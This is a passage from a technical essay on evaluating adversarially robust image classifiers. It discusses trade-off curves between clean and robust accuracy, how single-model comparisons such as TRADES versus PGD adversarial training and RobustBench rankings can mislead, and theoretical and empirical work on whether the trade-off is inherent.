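be the best robust accuracy among its models with clean accuracy of at least $c$. The curve of $M$ lies above the curve of $N$ over some range of clean accuracies if $R_M(c) \ge R_N(c)$ throughout the range, with a strict inequality somewhere. For every model that $N$ produces in that range, $M$ then has one that is at least as good on both accuracies. The curves cross if $M$ is ahead at some clean accuracies and $N$ at others. In that case neither method is better outright, and the choice depends on how much clean accuracy someone needs.

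Because of the maximum, a method isn't penalized for dominated models, which nobody has to use. The TRADES models at the high-beta end of the ResNet-10 sweep are an example.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, define a frontier for a whole network architecture. For each level of loss on clean inputs, the frontier gives the lowest loss under attack that any setting of the network's weights could achieve. They use losses because losses are easier to analyse than accuracies. No training method can do better than this frontier, but nobody can compute it exactly, so Deng and colleagues approximate it by training with different weightings of the two losses.

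Published claims that one method is better usually cover much less than the whole trade-off curve. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) plots several models trained with its own method, PAT, beside several from ordinary adversarial training. Some PAT models have lower clean accuracy than the adversarially trained ones, but on both datasets at least one PAT model lies beyond the Pareto frontier of adversarial training, with higher clean and robust accuracy. This result favors PAT at that clean accuracy but doesn't establish which method is better across the rest of the range. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024), changing the training radius of the proposed method, AR-AT, produces higher clean and robust accuracy than the reported models of two earlier methods, LBGAT and TRADES-AWP. AR-AT might not keep this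 advantage if the earlier methods were tuned with equal care.

### Trade-off curves and robustness curves

The literature also uses robustness curves, which are easy to confuse with trade-off curves. A robustness curve plots a single trained model's accuracy as the test radius varies, whereas a trade-off curve describes a method by plotting many trained models at one fixed test radius. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) lists the two as separate tools.

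A model's operating point consists of two heights on its robustness curve. The curve starts at clean accuracy, because at radius zero the attacker can't change anything, and its height at 8/255 is the usual robust accuracy. If two models are incomparable, one is ahead at radius zero and the other at the test radius, so their robustness curves must cross somewhere in between.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed how much the choice of radius can matter. They took small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published and attacked them with PGD at several radii. Besides PGD adversarial training, the methods include training with a "robust loss" (KW) and two that enlarge the distance between training pictures and the decision boundary (MMR). Robust accuracy in percent came out as follows:

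| Test radius | PGD adversarial training | KW | MMR with adversarial training | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

PGD adversarial training ranks first at a radius of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two sets of radii with no radius in common, there can be data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other is more robust at every radius in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three major conferences reported results at a single radius. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which tested 16 defended models with 15 attacks, had already adopted robustness curves for this reason.

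The rankings of more recent models also change with the perturbation radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured robustness curves for 30 models, most of them from RobustBench. On ImageNet, with a per-pixel limit on the perturbation, all ten models moved by at least two places. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on its Euclidean size, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five. That pool mixes models trained against different kinds of perturbation, which makes reordering more likely. Under the per-pixel limit, only one pair of curves crossed beyond the standard radius, which suggests that most of the reordering there happens at smaller radii, where clean accuracy has more influence on the result.

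Robustness curves can also be used to check the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends extending the curves until the attack succeeds on every image, because an attack that fails even with enormous perturbations is broken.

But a robustness curve still depends on the trade-off parameter. TRADES has one curve at beta 1 and another at beta 6, so whoever draws the plot has to pick a beta. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking methods by the area under the whole robustness curve. This removes the choice of test radius, but each method is still represented by whichever model its authors trained.

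### TRADES against PGD adversarial training in 2019

The paper that introduced TRADES is a good test case because Zhang and colleagues reported two models, where most authors would have reported one. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.031 and PGD-20 as the attack. The last two columns give the difference from PGD adversarial training in percentage points.

| Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Clean difference | Robust difference |
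|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | – |
| TRADES, beta 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 | +1.34 | +2.10 |
| TRADES, beta 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | −2.38 | +9.57 |

The paper's text emphasises the last row. Its introduction contrasts robust accuracy of about 57% with 47% or less for earlier defences, and its discussion of the results repeats the 56.61% figure for TRADES. A gain of nearly ten points is impressive, but the model at beta 6 has lower clean accuracy than the baseline, so neither model is better on both measures. From that row alone, a sceptic could suppose that PGD adversarial training would also reach 56% if it could give up 2.4 points of clean accuracy.

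The TRADES model with beta 1 rules out part of that explanation because it dominates the baseline, with higher robust accuracy and no loss of clean accuracy. The margin is much smaller, which is presumably why this result gets less attention, but it is better evidence that the method itself is an improvement.

The same pattern holds across the other defences in that comparison. The table gives clean accuracy for five earlier defences. The beta 6 model dominates only one of them, a weak model with 27.07% clean accuracy, while the beta 1 model dominates three. The remaining two aren't serious competitors, but they are incomparable with either version of TRADES because they have clean accuracy above 94% and practically no robust accuracy. The table gives no clean accuracy for another five defences, so dominance can't be checked for them.

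At beta 1, the lead of 1.34 points in clean accuracy is barely larger than the 1.2-point spread between runs that Gowal and colleagues found. The lead of 2.10 points in robust accuracy is more solid. There is also some doubt about the baseline. Its figures are for the model that Mądry and colleagues published, but the copy that Zhang and colleagues trained had only 85.49% clean accuracy, 0.57 points more than the beta 6 model. They tested that copy only with attacks built on other networks, so their paper has no robust accuracy for it that can be compared with the other figures.

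The dominance also does not hold on every network. On the ResNet-18 of Wang, Mo and colleagues, TRADES at beta 1 was less robust than PGD adversarial training.

RobustBench lists only the beta 6 model, in 67th place. The model of Mądry and colleagues is in 79th. Someone who looks up the two methods there sees one model ranked above the other, even though the two are incomparable.

### How the choice of model can decide a ranking

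The argument against ranking methods by a single operating point has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A method with a trade-off parameter is a family of models with different operating points.
2. Convention, or the authors' own judgement, determines which member of the family appears in the table.
3. Two incomparable models have no order until someone decides how many points of robust accuracy a point of clean accuracy is worth.
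4. A ranking of methods by one model each can therefore depend on which models people chose to report, even if every number in it is correct.

The sweeps of beta show that TRADES is a family of methods, one for each value of beta. Zhang and colleagues chose a beta of 1 or 6, and Ma and colleagues chose 9. Both choices are reasonable, but the method doesn't determine either of them.

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares its method, RPAT++, with an earlier one, ReBAT. ReBAT can optionally use a larger training radius (for example, 10/255) in the later part of training. The paper reports this version separately from its main comparison because it doesn't quite fit the usual rules for a fair test. It gives each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

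| Model | Best: clean (%) | Best: robust (%) | Final: clean (%) | Final: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09 | 50.72 | 82.05 | 50.70 |
| ReBAT, larger radius | 77.57 | 50.91 | 78.82 | 51.09 |
| RPAT++ | 82.63 | 51.00 | 82.76 | 50.71 |

RPAT++ dominates the standard version of ReBAT at both checkpoints, although its lead in robust accuracy at the end of training is only 0.01 points. Sorting by robust accuracy puts RPAT++ first at the best checkpoint, by 0.09 points, and the larger-radius ReBAT first at the final one, by 0.38 points. This ranking ignores the largest difference in the table, the four to five points of clean accuracy between those two models. The convention about the training radius is useful here because it excludes a model that gives up over three points of clean accuracy for a few tenths of a point of robust accuracy. It is still a convention, though, and it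 determines which version of ReBAT the reader sees.

A simple calculation illustrates the premise about incomparable models. Suppose an attacker tampers with a share $p$ of the pictures a model receives, and all mistakes are equally serious. A model with clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$ then has an expected accuracy of $(1-p)\,c + p\,r$. Of the three models from 2019, TRADES at beta 1 is the best choice if $p$ is below about 33%, and TRADES at beta 6 is the best choice above that, so choosing between them requires a value for $p$. The PGD-trained model is never the best choice, because TRADES at beta 1 dominates it.

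The harm done by mistakes matters just as much. If attackers tamper with 1% of the pictures, beta 6 is the better choice only if a mistake under attack does more than about 49 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues likewise write that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and mistakes under attack do little harm.

Two invented methods, A and B, show what can happen to a ranking when curves cross. Each has a trade-off parameter with four settings.

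| Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy of A (%) | Robust accuracy of B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 45 |
| 87 | 47 | 49 |
| 84 | 52 | 51 |
| 81 | 54 | 52 |

B has higher robust accuracy at 90% and 87% clean accuracy, and A has higher robust accuracy at 84% and 81%. If straight lines join the points, the curves cross at 85%. A paper that compares the methods only at 87% would rank B first by two points, while one that compares them only at 84% would rank A first by one point.

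Papers rarely compare methods at such closely matched settings. If a table can show each method at any one of its four settings, there are 16 possible tables. Sorting by robust accuracy puts A first in eight, B first in seven, and the two tie in one. One model dominates the other in only five of the 16. The Pareto frontier of all eight models consists of B at 90% and 87% and A at 84% and 81%.

A single-point ranking can be wrong even when the trade-off curves don't cross. If method C is two points more robust than A at every clean accuracy, its curve lies above A's everywhere. But a table that lists C at 87% clean and 49% robust accuracy, and A at 84% clean and 52% robust accuracy, would rank A first by three points.

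Trade-off curves do seem to cross in practice. DBAT, which has separate output classes for clean and adversarial images, is ahead of TRADES at high clean accuracy, but TRADES reaches higher robust accuracy than DBAT ever does. A list sorted by robust accuracy would put TRADES first.

### The case for ranking by robust accuracy

The field set out to improve robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to find out which ideas in robust training work, when many published defences had turned out to be far weaker than their authors believed. For that purpose, a single, well-measured number has clear advantages. Robust accuracy also depends partly on clean accuracy, since every mistake on a clean image counts as a mistake under attack too.

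The leaderboard's rules fit this goal. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model for the maintainers. The model must have gradients that aren't zero almost everywhere, always give the same output for the same image, and make predictions without running an optimisation loop. These restrictions exist because defences that break them tend to make attacks fail without making the model more robust. There is no minimum clean accuracy. The table has columns for standard (clean) accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, the best known robust accuracy, a warning about unreliable evaluations, extra training data, architecture and venue. Both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards rank entries by the best known robust accuracy, and the maintainers say on the project page that this is the figure they are interested in.

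If the goal is the highest robust accuracy at 8/255, this order is the right one. Clean accuracy is in plain view in the next column, and Croce and colleagues also published a scatter plot of 54 models with both accuracies. The trouble starts when readers use the order for some other purpose. In terms of the calculation with $p$, sorting by robust accuracy assumes that attackers tamper with every picture. The model in 92nd place on RobustBench has 44.73% clean and 32.64% robust accuracy, and the one just below it has 92.80% and 29.35%. The higher-ranked model would be the better choice only if attackers tampered with more than about 94% of the pictures. (It does come with a proof of robustness for most of the pictures it gets right under attack, which some users may value for its own sake.)

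This is an extreme case, but incomparable neighbours are also common near the top. In nine of the 19 neighbouring pairs among the first 20 models, the lower-ranked model has the higher clean accuracy. The model in 12th place has 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy, while the one in 18th has 93.69% and 63.89%. Faghri and colleagues note that the field evaluates models by robust accuracy at fixed radii, even though the models' clean accuracy is usually lower. They say that people in practice want a classifier that is accurate on the test set and also as robust as possible, which puts clean accuracy first.

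A leaderboard could also offer more than one ranking. MultiRobustBench, which covers robustness to many kinds of attack, lets users switch between a ranking by average score and one by worst-case score.

Another defence of single-point comparison is that default settings are part of a method. Researchers publish a complete recipe, with a loss, a training schedule and a value of beta, and most users will run it as it stands. If a method does well only after tuning, that is a weakness, and a comparison at the defaults exposes it. Common defaults also limit cherry-picking, because researchers who could choose the setting for every method in their table could easily choose settings that favour their own.

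These arguments support comparing recipes. A comparison at the default settings can show that one recipe produces a more robust model than another, which is a fair basis for recommending it. But that comparison alone can't show that the new loss function is responsible, because the two defaults may balance clean and robust accuracy differently, even if both use the same value of beta.

People who deploy a classifier need only one model, not a whole curve, but which model is best depends on how often attackers tamper with the pictures. If they tamper with 10% of them, the best of the eight models of A and B is B's model with 90% clean accuracy, which has an expected accuracy of 85.5%. If they tamper with 80%, the best is A's model with 81% clean accuracy, which has an expected accuracy of 59.4%. A ranking made for one of these attack rates would mislead a user who faces the other.

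Bunzel adds that such users need to know how much clean accuracy they lose by choosing the robust model over an ordinary one. A clean accuracy of 84% might mean a loss of two points, which a business could accept as a kind of insurance, or of ten points, which could make the model unusable. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard are on average 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier, and on ImageNet the gap is 13.06 points. Bunzel reports robust accuracy beside these losses and declines to merge the two into one score, arguing that the trade-off is "inherently two-dimensional".

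Measuring a full trade-off curve also takes far more computation. Adversarial training typically requires more than ten times as much as ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues. Comparing ten methods at one setting each takes ten training runs. Using five settings per method, with three repetitions of each to measure the noise, takes 150. Almost no one could run a full sweep for the model at the top of RobustBench, a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images.

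This objection matters most in practice. It explains why single points are so common, but it doesn't make a single point more informative. Researchers can also do better without a full sweep. Zhang and colleagues trained one additional model, at beta 1, and it was the only one in their comparison that dominated PGD adversarial training. A sweep on a small network is also feasible, though its results may not hold for a large one.

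### When one operating point is enough

Comparing one model per method can be enough if the new model beats the old one on both clean and robust accuracy by more than the variation between training runs. Anyone who would have used the old model can then switch without losing either kind of accuracy. This conclusion doesn't extend to users who would have trained the old method with different settings. For example, TRADES at beta 1 is a better choice than the 2019 PGD-trained model for anyone content with 87.30% clean accuracy, but it offers little to someone who needs 92%.

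One point is also enough if the researchers fix the clean accuracy beforehand. They choose a target, say 85%, tune every method until it reaches that level, and then rank the methods by robust accuracy. This ranking is legitimate because it compares the methods' trade-off curves at the same clean accuracy. Deng and colleagues define each point of their frontier in the same way, as the lowest loss under attack for a given loss on clean inputs.

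Two methods sometimes reach nearly the same clean accuracy by chance. On the wider network used by Wang, Mo and colleagues, TRADES at beta 1 was only 0.12 points below PGD adversarial training in clean accuracy and 3.7 points above it in robust accuracy. Neither model is better on both measures, but the difference in clean accuracy is far smaller than the usual variation between runs, so it is fair to credit TRADES with the gain in robust accuracy.

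Researchers need to set the target clean accuracy before they see the results. If they had already seen the curves of A and B, they could make B win by matching the methods at 87% or make A win by matching them at 84%, and either comparison would look controlled. Taking the target from the application, such as the lowest clean accuracy acceptable for a product, prevents this.

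## Whether the trade-off is inherent, and what moves the whole frontier

Robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. This loss may be inherent in the images, in which case no method can avoid it, or it may result from how people currently train networks. If training is the cause, a better method or more data might raise both clean and robust accuracy.

Whether the trade-off is inherent depends on which classifiers are compared. For a given image distribution, perturbation type and perturbation radius, the outermost Pareto frontier consists of the classifiers that no other possible classifier dominates, including classifiers that nobody could write down. The frontier for a single network architecture lies on or inside this one, and the frontier of models that people can train with finite data and computing time lies further in. The trade-off is inherent only if it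 exists on the outermost frontier, meaning that no single classifier has both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. The curves in papers on training methods all lie inside the outermost frontier.

### Two problems with a provable conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem where every classifier faces the trade-off in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input number equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%, and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ numbers are each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is tiny. Each of these weak features alone barely predicts the label, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99% of the time if $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$.

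An attacker who can change every number by $2\eta$ can move the centre of each bell curve to the other side of zero. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, while the first number barely changes. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for any classifier and any radius of at least $2\eta$,

$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

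With $p = 0.95$, the factor in front of $\delta$ is 19, which comes from the inputs where the first number and the weak features indicate different labels. Out of 100 clean inputs, the first number is wrong in five, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four of those right by following the weak features. If an attacker then shifts the weak features of all 100, there are 95 inputs where the first number is right and the weak features indicate the wrong label. These look just like the original five, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five and gets at most 19 of the 95 right. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 76%. A classifier that uses only the first number has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

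More training data can't remove the trade-off, because the proof is about the distribution itself. The proof holds only if the first feature is imperfect. If $p$ were 1, that feature alone would give a perfect and robust classifier.

The conflict is more extreme in the toy problem of Zhang and colleagues, where the labels alternate in stripes. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, gets every input wrong under attack, while a constant classifier gets half of them right. But the stripes are only as wide as the attack radius, so an allowed perturbation can change the true label. The usual radii are meant to prevent this.

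The trade-off disappears when the stripes are wide enough. With stripes of width $w$ and an attack radius of $r$, a classifier that follows the labels exactly has a robust accuracy of about $1 - 2r/w$, since only points within $r$ of an edge are vulnerable. Once $w$ is more than $4r$, this beats the constant classifier's 50%, and no other classifier does better on either clean or robust accuracy. Robust accuracy still isn't perfect (it is 80% when the stripes are ten times as wide as the radius), so a ceiling on robust accuracy doesn't by itself mean that there is a trade-off.

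### The case that the conflict is avoidable

Real pictures may be more like wide stripes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close pictures from different classes come to each other. (One of the co-authors is Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper.) For every picture they found the nearest training picture with a different label, counting distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the smallest distances:

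| Dataset | Twice the attack radius | Between training pictures | From test to training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They first set aside a handful of noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels in the last two datasets.

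They proved that, given such a gap, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It computes the distance from the input to the nearest possible picture of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. If the measured gap holds for all possible pictures, a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 0.212 from every other class. A perturbation of 0.031 changes each distance by at most 0.031, so the perturbed picture is still at most 0.031 from the cat class and at least 0.181 from the others.

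Yang and colleagues' theorem is about every picture that could ever belong to a class, but they acknowledge that they measured only samples. In those samples, a test cat is at least 0.220 from every training picture of another class, but it may be even further from every training cat. Yang and colleagues argue that pictures from different classes that nearly coincide must at least be rare, since the test sets contain almost none.

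Yang and colleagues also reply to Tsipras and colleagues. The two classes in that example overlap, because the bell curves extend forever and the first feature is sometimes wrong, and the proof holds only when the radius is large compared with the distance between the classes. Neither condition matches the measured datasets, so the theorem is still valid but is a poor explanation for the results on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods instead. PGD adversarial training and TRADES both did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed that gap for TRADES and raised both its clean and robust test accuracy.

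Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also attribute the loss of clean accuracy to learning from too few examples. They argue that people can't see the perturbations, so a human is already an accurate and robust classifier. They therefore try to explain why training on correctly labelled perturbed images would reduce clean accuracy.

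In their simplest example, the true rule multiplies three input numbers by three weights and adds the results. The first two weights are 1 and 0. The learner has one training example, which reveals only the third weight, and it chooses the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the first two to 0. Adding a second example with the input (1, 1, 0) and the correct output, 1, changes them to ½ and ½. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. If the second input number has more than three times the variance of the first, the test error goes up. Enough examples to determine all three weights would remove the harm.

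The earlier paper *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) makes the same point with an example of fitting a curve to a staircase-shaped function. It also reports that adding unlabelled points mostly removes the trade-off in that example.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training shrinks as the training set grows. But Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were very few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and began to hurt it when there were more. Both findings may be right. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a concurrent analysis by Min and others in which, for small perturbations, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then disappears.

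The trade-off also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations and shifts instead of pixel changes, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

Another explanation is that adversarial training increases the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary, more than necessary in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found this in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*. Their method, HAT, adds deliberately mislabelled examples to limit the effect, and they report higher clean accuracy without reducing robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) gives much the same explanation. If it is correct, part of the drop in clean accuracy comes from the training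 loss, and a different loss could recover it without new data.

### What existence says about trained models

A valid existence proof of this kind can have very little bearing on trained networks. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) illustrate this in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They prove that, for two classes and with no restriction on the shape of the classifier, the boundaries of the Bayes classifier and the classifier that minimises robust error are never further apart than a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or a constant times $\epsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

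This is a distance between boundaries, not a difference in accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy is probably smaller still, because under their assumptions both labels are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary. Those assumptions require each label's probability to change gradually, which excludes the stripes, where it jumps from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues describe the example of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but that theorem covers every classifier. The new bound instead doesn't apply because the example's first feature takes only two values. For linear classifiers, Morris and colleagues cite Nakkiran's proof of a severe conflict, which Nakkiran attributed to the classifiers being too simple.

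Morris and colleagues extend the guarantee to finite training sets, but the number of samples required grows like $\epsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $C$ lies between 1.5 and 3. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and a radius of about 1/32, even $C = 1.5$ gives a number with nearly 7,000 digits, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. Fewer samples may well be enough in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a training set of realistic size.

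The humans in Raghunathan and colleagues' argument may not be fully robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best model. Some of the pictures no longer fitted their labels, so an attack of radius 8/255 can occasionally make a label invalid. From this small test, they estimate that human accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, whose classifier could recover the original label from pixel distances that people don't notice. As with the wide stripes, a 90% ceiling wouldn't prove that reaching it requires giving up clean accuracy.

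On CIFAR-10, the outermost frontier may be at or near 100% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 90% or more. PGD adversarial training on the 50,000 training images reaches about 85% clean accuracy and 51% robust accuracy. Competing methods typically differ by only a few points, far less than their distance from that frontier. The existence results don't show which method is ahead or how much clean accuracy each gives up for a given gain in robust accuracy, but they are a reason to look for changes that raise both.

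### Robust Alignment

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) claim to have found such a change. They studied training pictures that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify with a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Reducing the training perturbation for these boundary pictures, even to zero, hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing it for the remaining pictures badly damaged robustness.

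Their method, RAAT, gives boundary pictures a smaller perturbation and adds a term to the loss. It makes two random variants of each picture, attacks both and blends the results. The network's prediction for the blend should then match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked variants. An earlier method, Cons-AT, only asks for the predictions on the two attacked variants to agree. The CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, are averages of three runs:

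| Method | ResNet-18: clean (%) | ResNet-18: robust (%) | WRN-28-10: clean (%) | WRN-28-10: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.92 | 46.74 | 87.49 | 50.96 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 | 85.35 | 51.88 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 | 86.90 | 50.83 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 87.54 | 51.76 |

On ResNet-18, RAAT has higher clean and robust accuracy than the other three methods. It beats PGD adversarial training by 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy, but its lead over Cons-AT is under 0.3 points on both, about the size of the spread between runs. On the wider network, RAAT still beats PGD adversarial training on both measures, though their clean accuracies are practically equal. TRADES has 0.12 points more robust accuracy than RAAT there, but 2.2 points less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with the wider network, RAAT has slightly lower clean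 accuracy than PGD adversarial training (59.89% against 59.95%) and half a point more robust accuracy.

Both accuracies can therefore rise together, by about a point, without new data or a larger network, but the trade-off remains. A variant called RAAT++, which uses a different loss, reaches 52.10% robust accuracy on the wider network but only 82.80% clean accuracy. The main results include one model per method, so we can't tell from them whether RAAT's whole curve is further out.

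The same paper lists HAT as a competing method on CIFAR-100, with 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy using ResNet-18. PGD adversarial training has 56.56% and 25.02%, so in these figures HAT does trade robustness for clean accuracy. However, the HAT figures come from an earlier publication with its own training setup, so this comparison can't show whether the excessive-margin account is right.

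### More pictures and larger networks

Data has a much larger effect than any of these changes to the loss. Gowal and colleagues trained small and large networks with PGD adversarial training, with and without their 500,000 extra images:

| Network | CIFAR-10 only: clean (%) | CIFAR-10 only: robust (%) | Extra images: clean (%) | Extra images: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
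| WRN-46-20 | 87.22 | 53.24 | 92.08 | 61.14 |

For the smaller network, the extra images add 6.1 points of clean accuracy and 7.6 points of robust accuracy. Switching to the larger network adds 2.4 points to each without the extra images, and 1.2 clean and 2.7 robust points with them. The runs with extra images also used batches of 1,024 instead of 128, but the batch size doesn't explain the gain, because on CIFAR-10 alone the larger batches gave slightly worse results than the smaller ones (83.54% clean and 50.60% robust accuracy).

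The choice of images matters as well as their number. Gowal and colleagues selected new sets from the same source, ranking images by how confidently an ordinary classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class. Robust accuracy rose from 57.29% with 200,000 images to 59.12% with 500,000, then fell to 58.89% with one million, probably because the later images fit the ten classes less well.

Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 extra images in robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels the extra images, and a second network then trains robustly on these and the original training images. They also gave the extra images to ordinary training, so their results show how much of the trade-off remains when both methods use the extra data. Robust accuracy here is measured under a 20-step attack.

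| Training | Extra images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD adversarial training | no | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | no | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

PGD adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points with the extra images, compared with 7.9 points without them. The two versions of robust self-training still trade 2.2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy.

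Most recent work gets its extra training images from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws for how robust accuracy depends on network size and on the amount and quality of synthetic data. They found that earlier record models had used more compute than they needed to reach their level of robustness. Their own best model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. The same laws predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly towards the plateau near 90%, so scale alone is an impractical way to reach it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes in its review of this work that poor synthetic images limit the benefit of scale.

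A diffusion model can supply features as well as training images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, added a term to the TRADES loss that pulls the classifier's internal features for an attacked image towards those a frozen diffusion model computes for the same image. They report consistent gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 1, 20 and 50 million synthetic images, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

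### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Data and network size move the whole curve, so a comparison must hold them fixed to show that a training method moves it outward. It must also hold computing time, the test radius and the attack fixed. Suppose a paper compared TRADES with the extra images of Gowal and colleagues (88.36% clean, 59.45% robust) to PGD adversarial training without them (84.85% and 50.80%). TRADES would dominate by 3.5 points on clean accuracy and 8.7 on robust accuracy. When both methods use the images, TRADES is one point ahead on robust accuracy and 2.6 points behind on clean accuracy, so neither dominates.

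A ranking at one level of resources may not hold at another. MART had the highest robust accuracy of the three methods that Gowal and colleagues compared when they used no extra data. With the extra images, PGD adversarial training dominates MART, which has 90.45% clean accuracy and 58.25% robust accuracy.

A gain from a method designed to exploit extra data can still be attributed to the method if the methods it is compared with use the same data. Robust consistency training, which only requires stable predictions on the unlabelled images, used the same images as robust self-training. The TRADES version of robust self-training beats it by more than six points on both clean and robust accuracy, so that gain comes from the method.

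Computing time is harder to equalise. RAAT attacks two variants of every image, so a fair comparison should give the baseline the same extra time, in a form that helps it. Training the baseline for longer won't do, because robust accuracy fell by 0.64 points when Gowal and colleagues doubled the number of passes through CIFAR-10.

Synthetic images and pretrained networks should also count as resources. The diffusion model that Huang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 needed no photographs from outside the dataset, but training it and generating up to 50 million images took compute. Their ImageNet classifiers start from the weights of DINOv3, a separately pretrained network. A gain can be attributed to the new loss term only if the model without it starts from the same weights and trains on the same synthetic images.

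## When a reported gain is a move along the curve

A reported gain in robust accuracy over a baseline can have more than one cause. The new training method may reach pairs of clean and robust accuracy that the baseline can't reach at any setting, which is an outward move of the curve. It may only have moved to a different part of much the same curve, which is a trade-off shift. Or the attack used for testing may have missed many of the new model's mistakes.

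These parts add up. Write $c_N$ and $r_N$ for the clean and robust accuracy of the new model, and $r_B$ for the robust accuracy of the baseline model. As before, $R_B(c)$ is the best robust accuracy the baseline method can offer with clean accuracy of at least $c$. Tests overestimate robust accuracy by some amount, $e_N$ for the new model and $e_B$ for the baseline. Then

$$\text{measured gain} = \underbrace{r_N - R_B(c_N)}_{\text{outward move}} + \underbrace{R_B(c_N) - r_B}_{\text{trade-off shift}} + \underbrace{e_N - e_B}_{\text{mismeasurement}}$$

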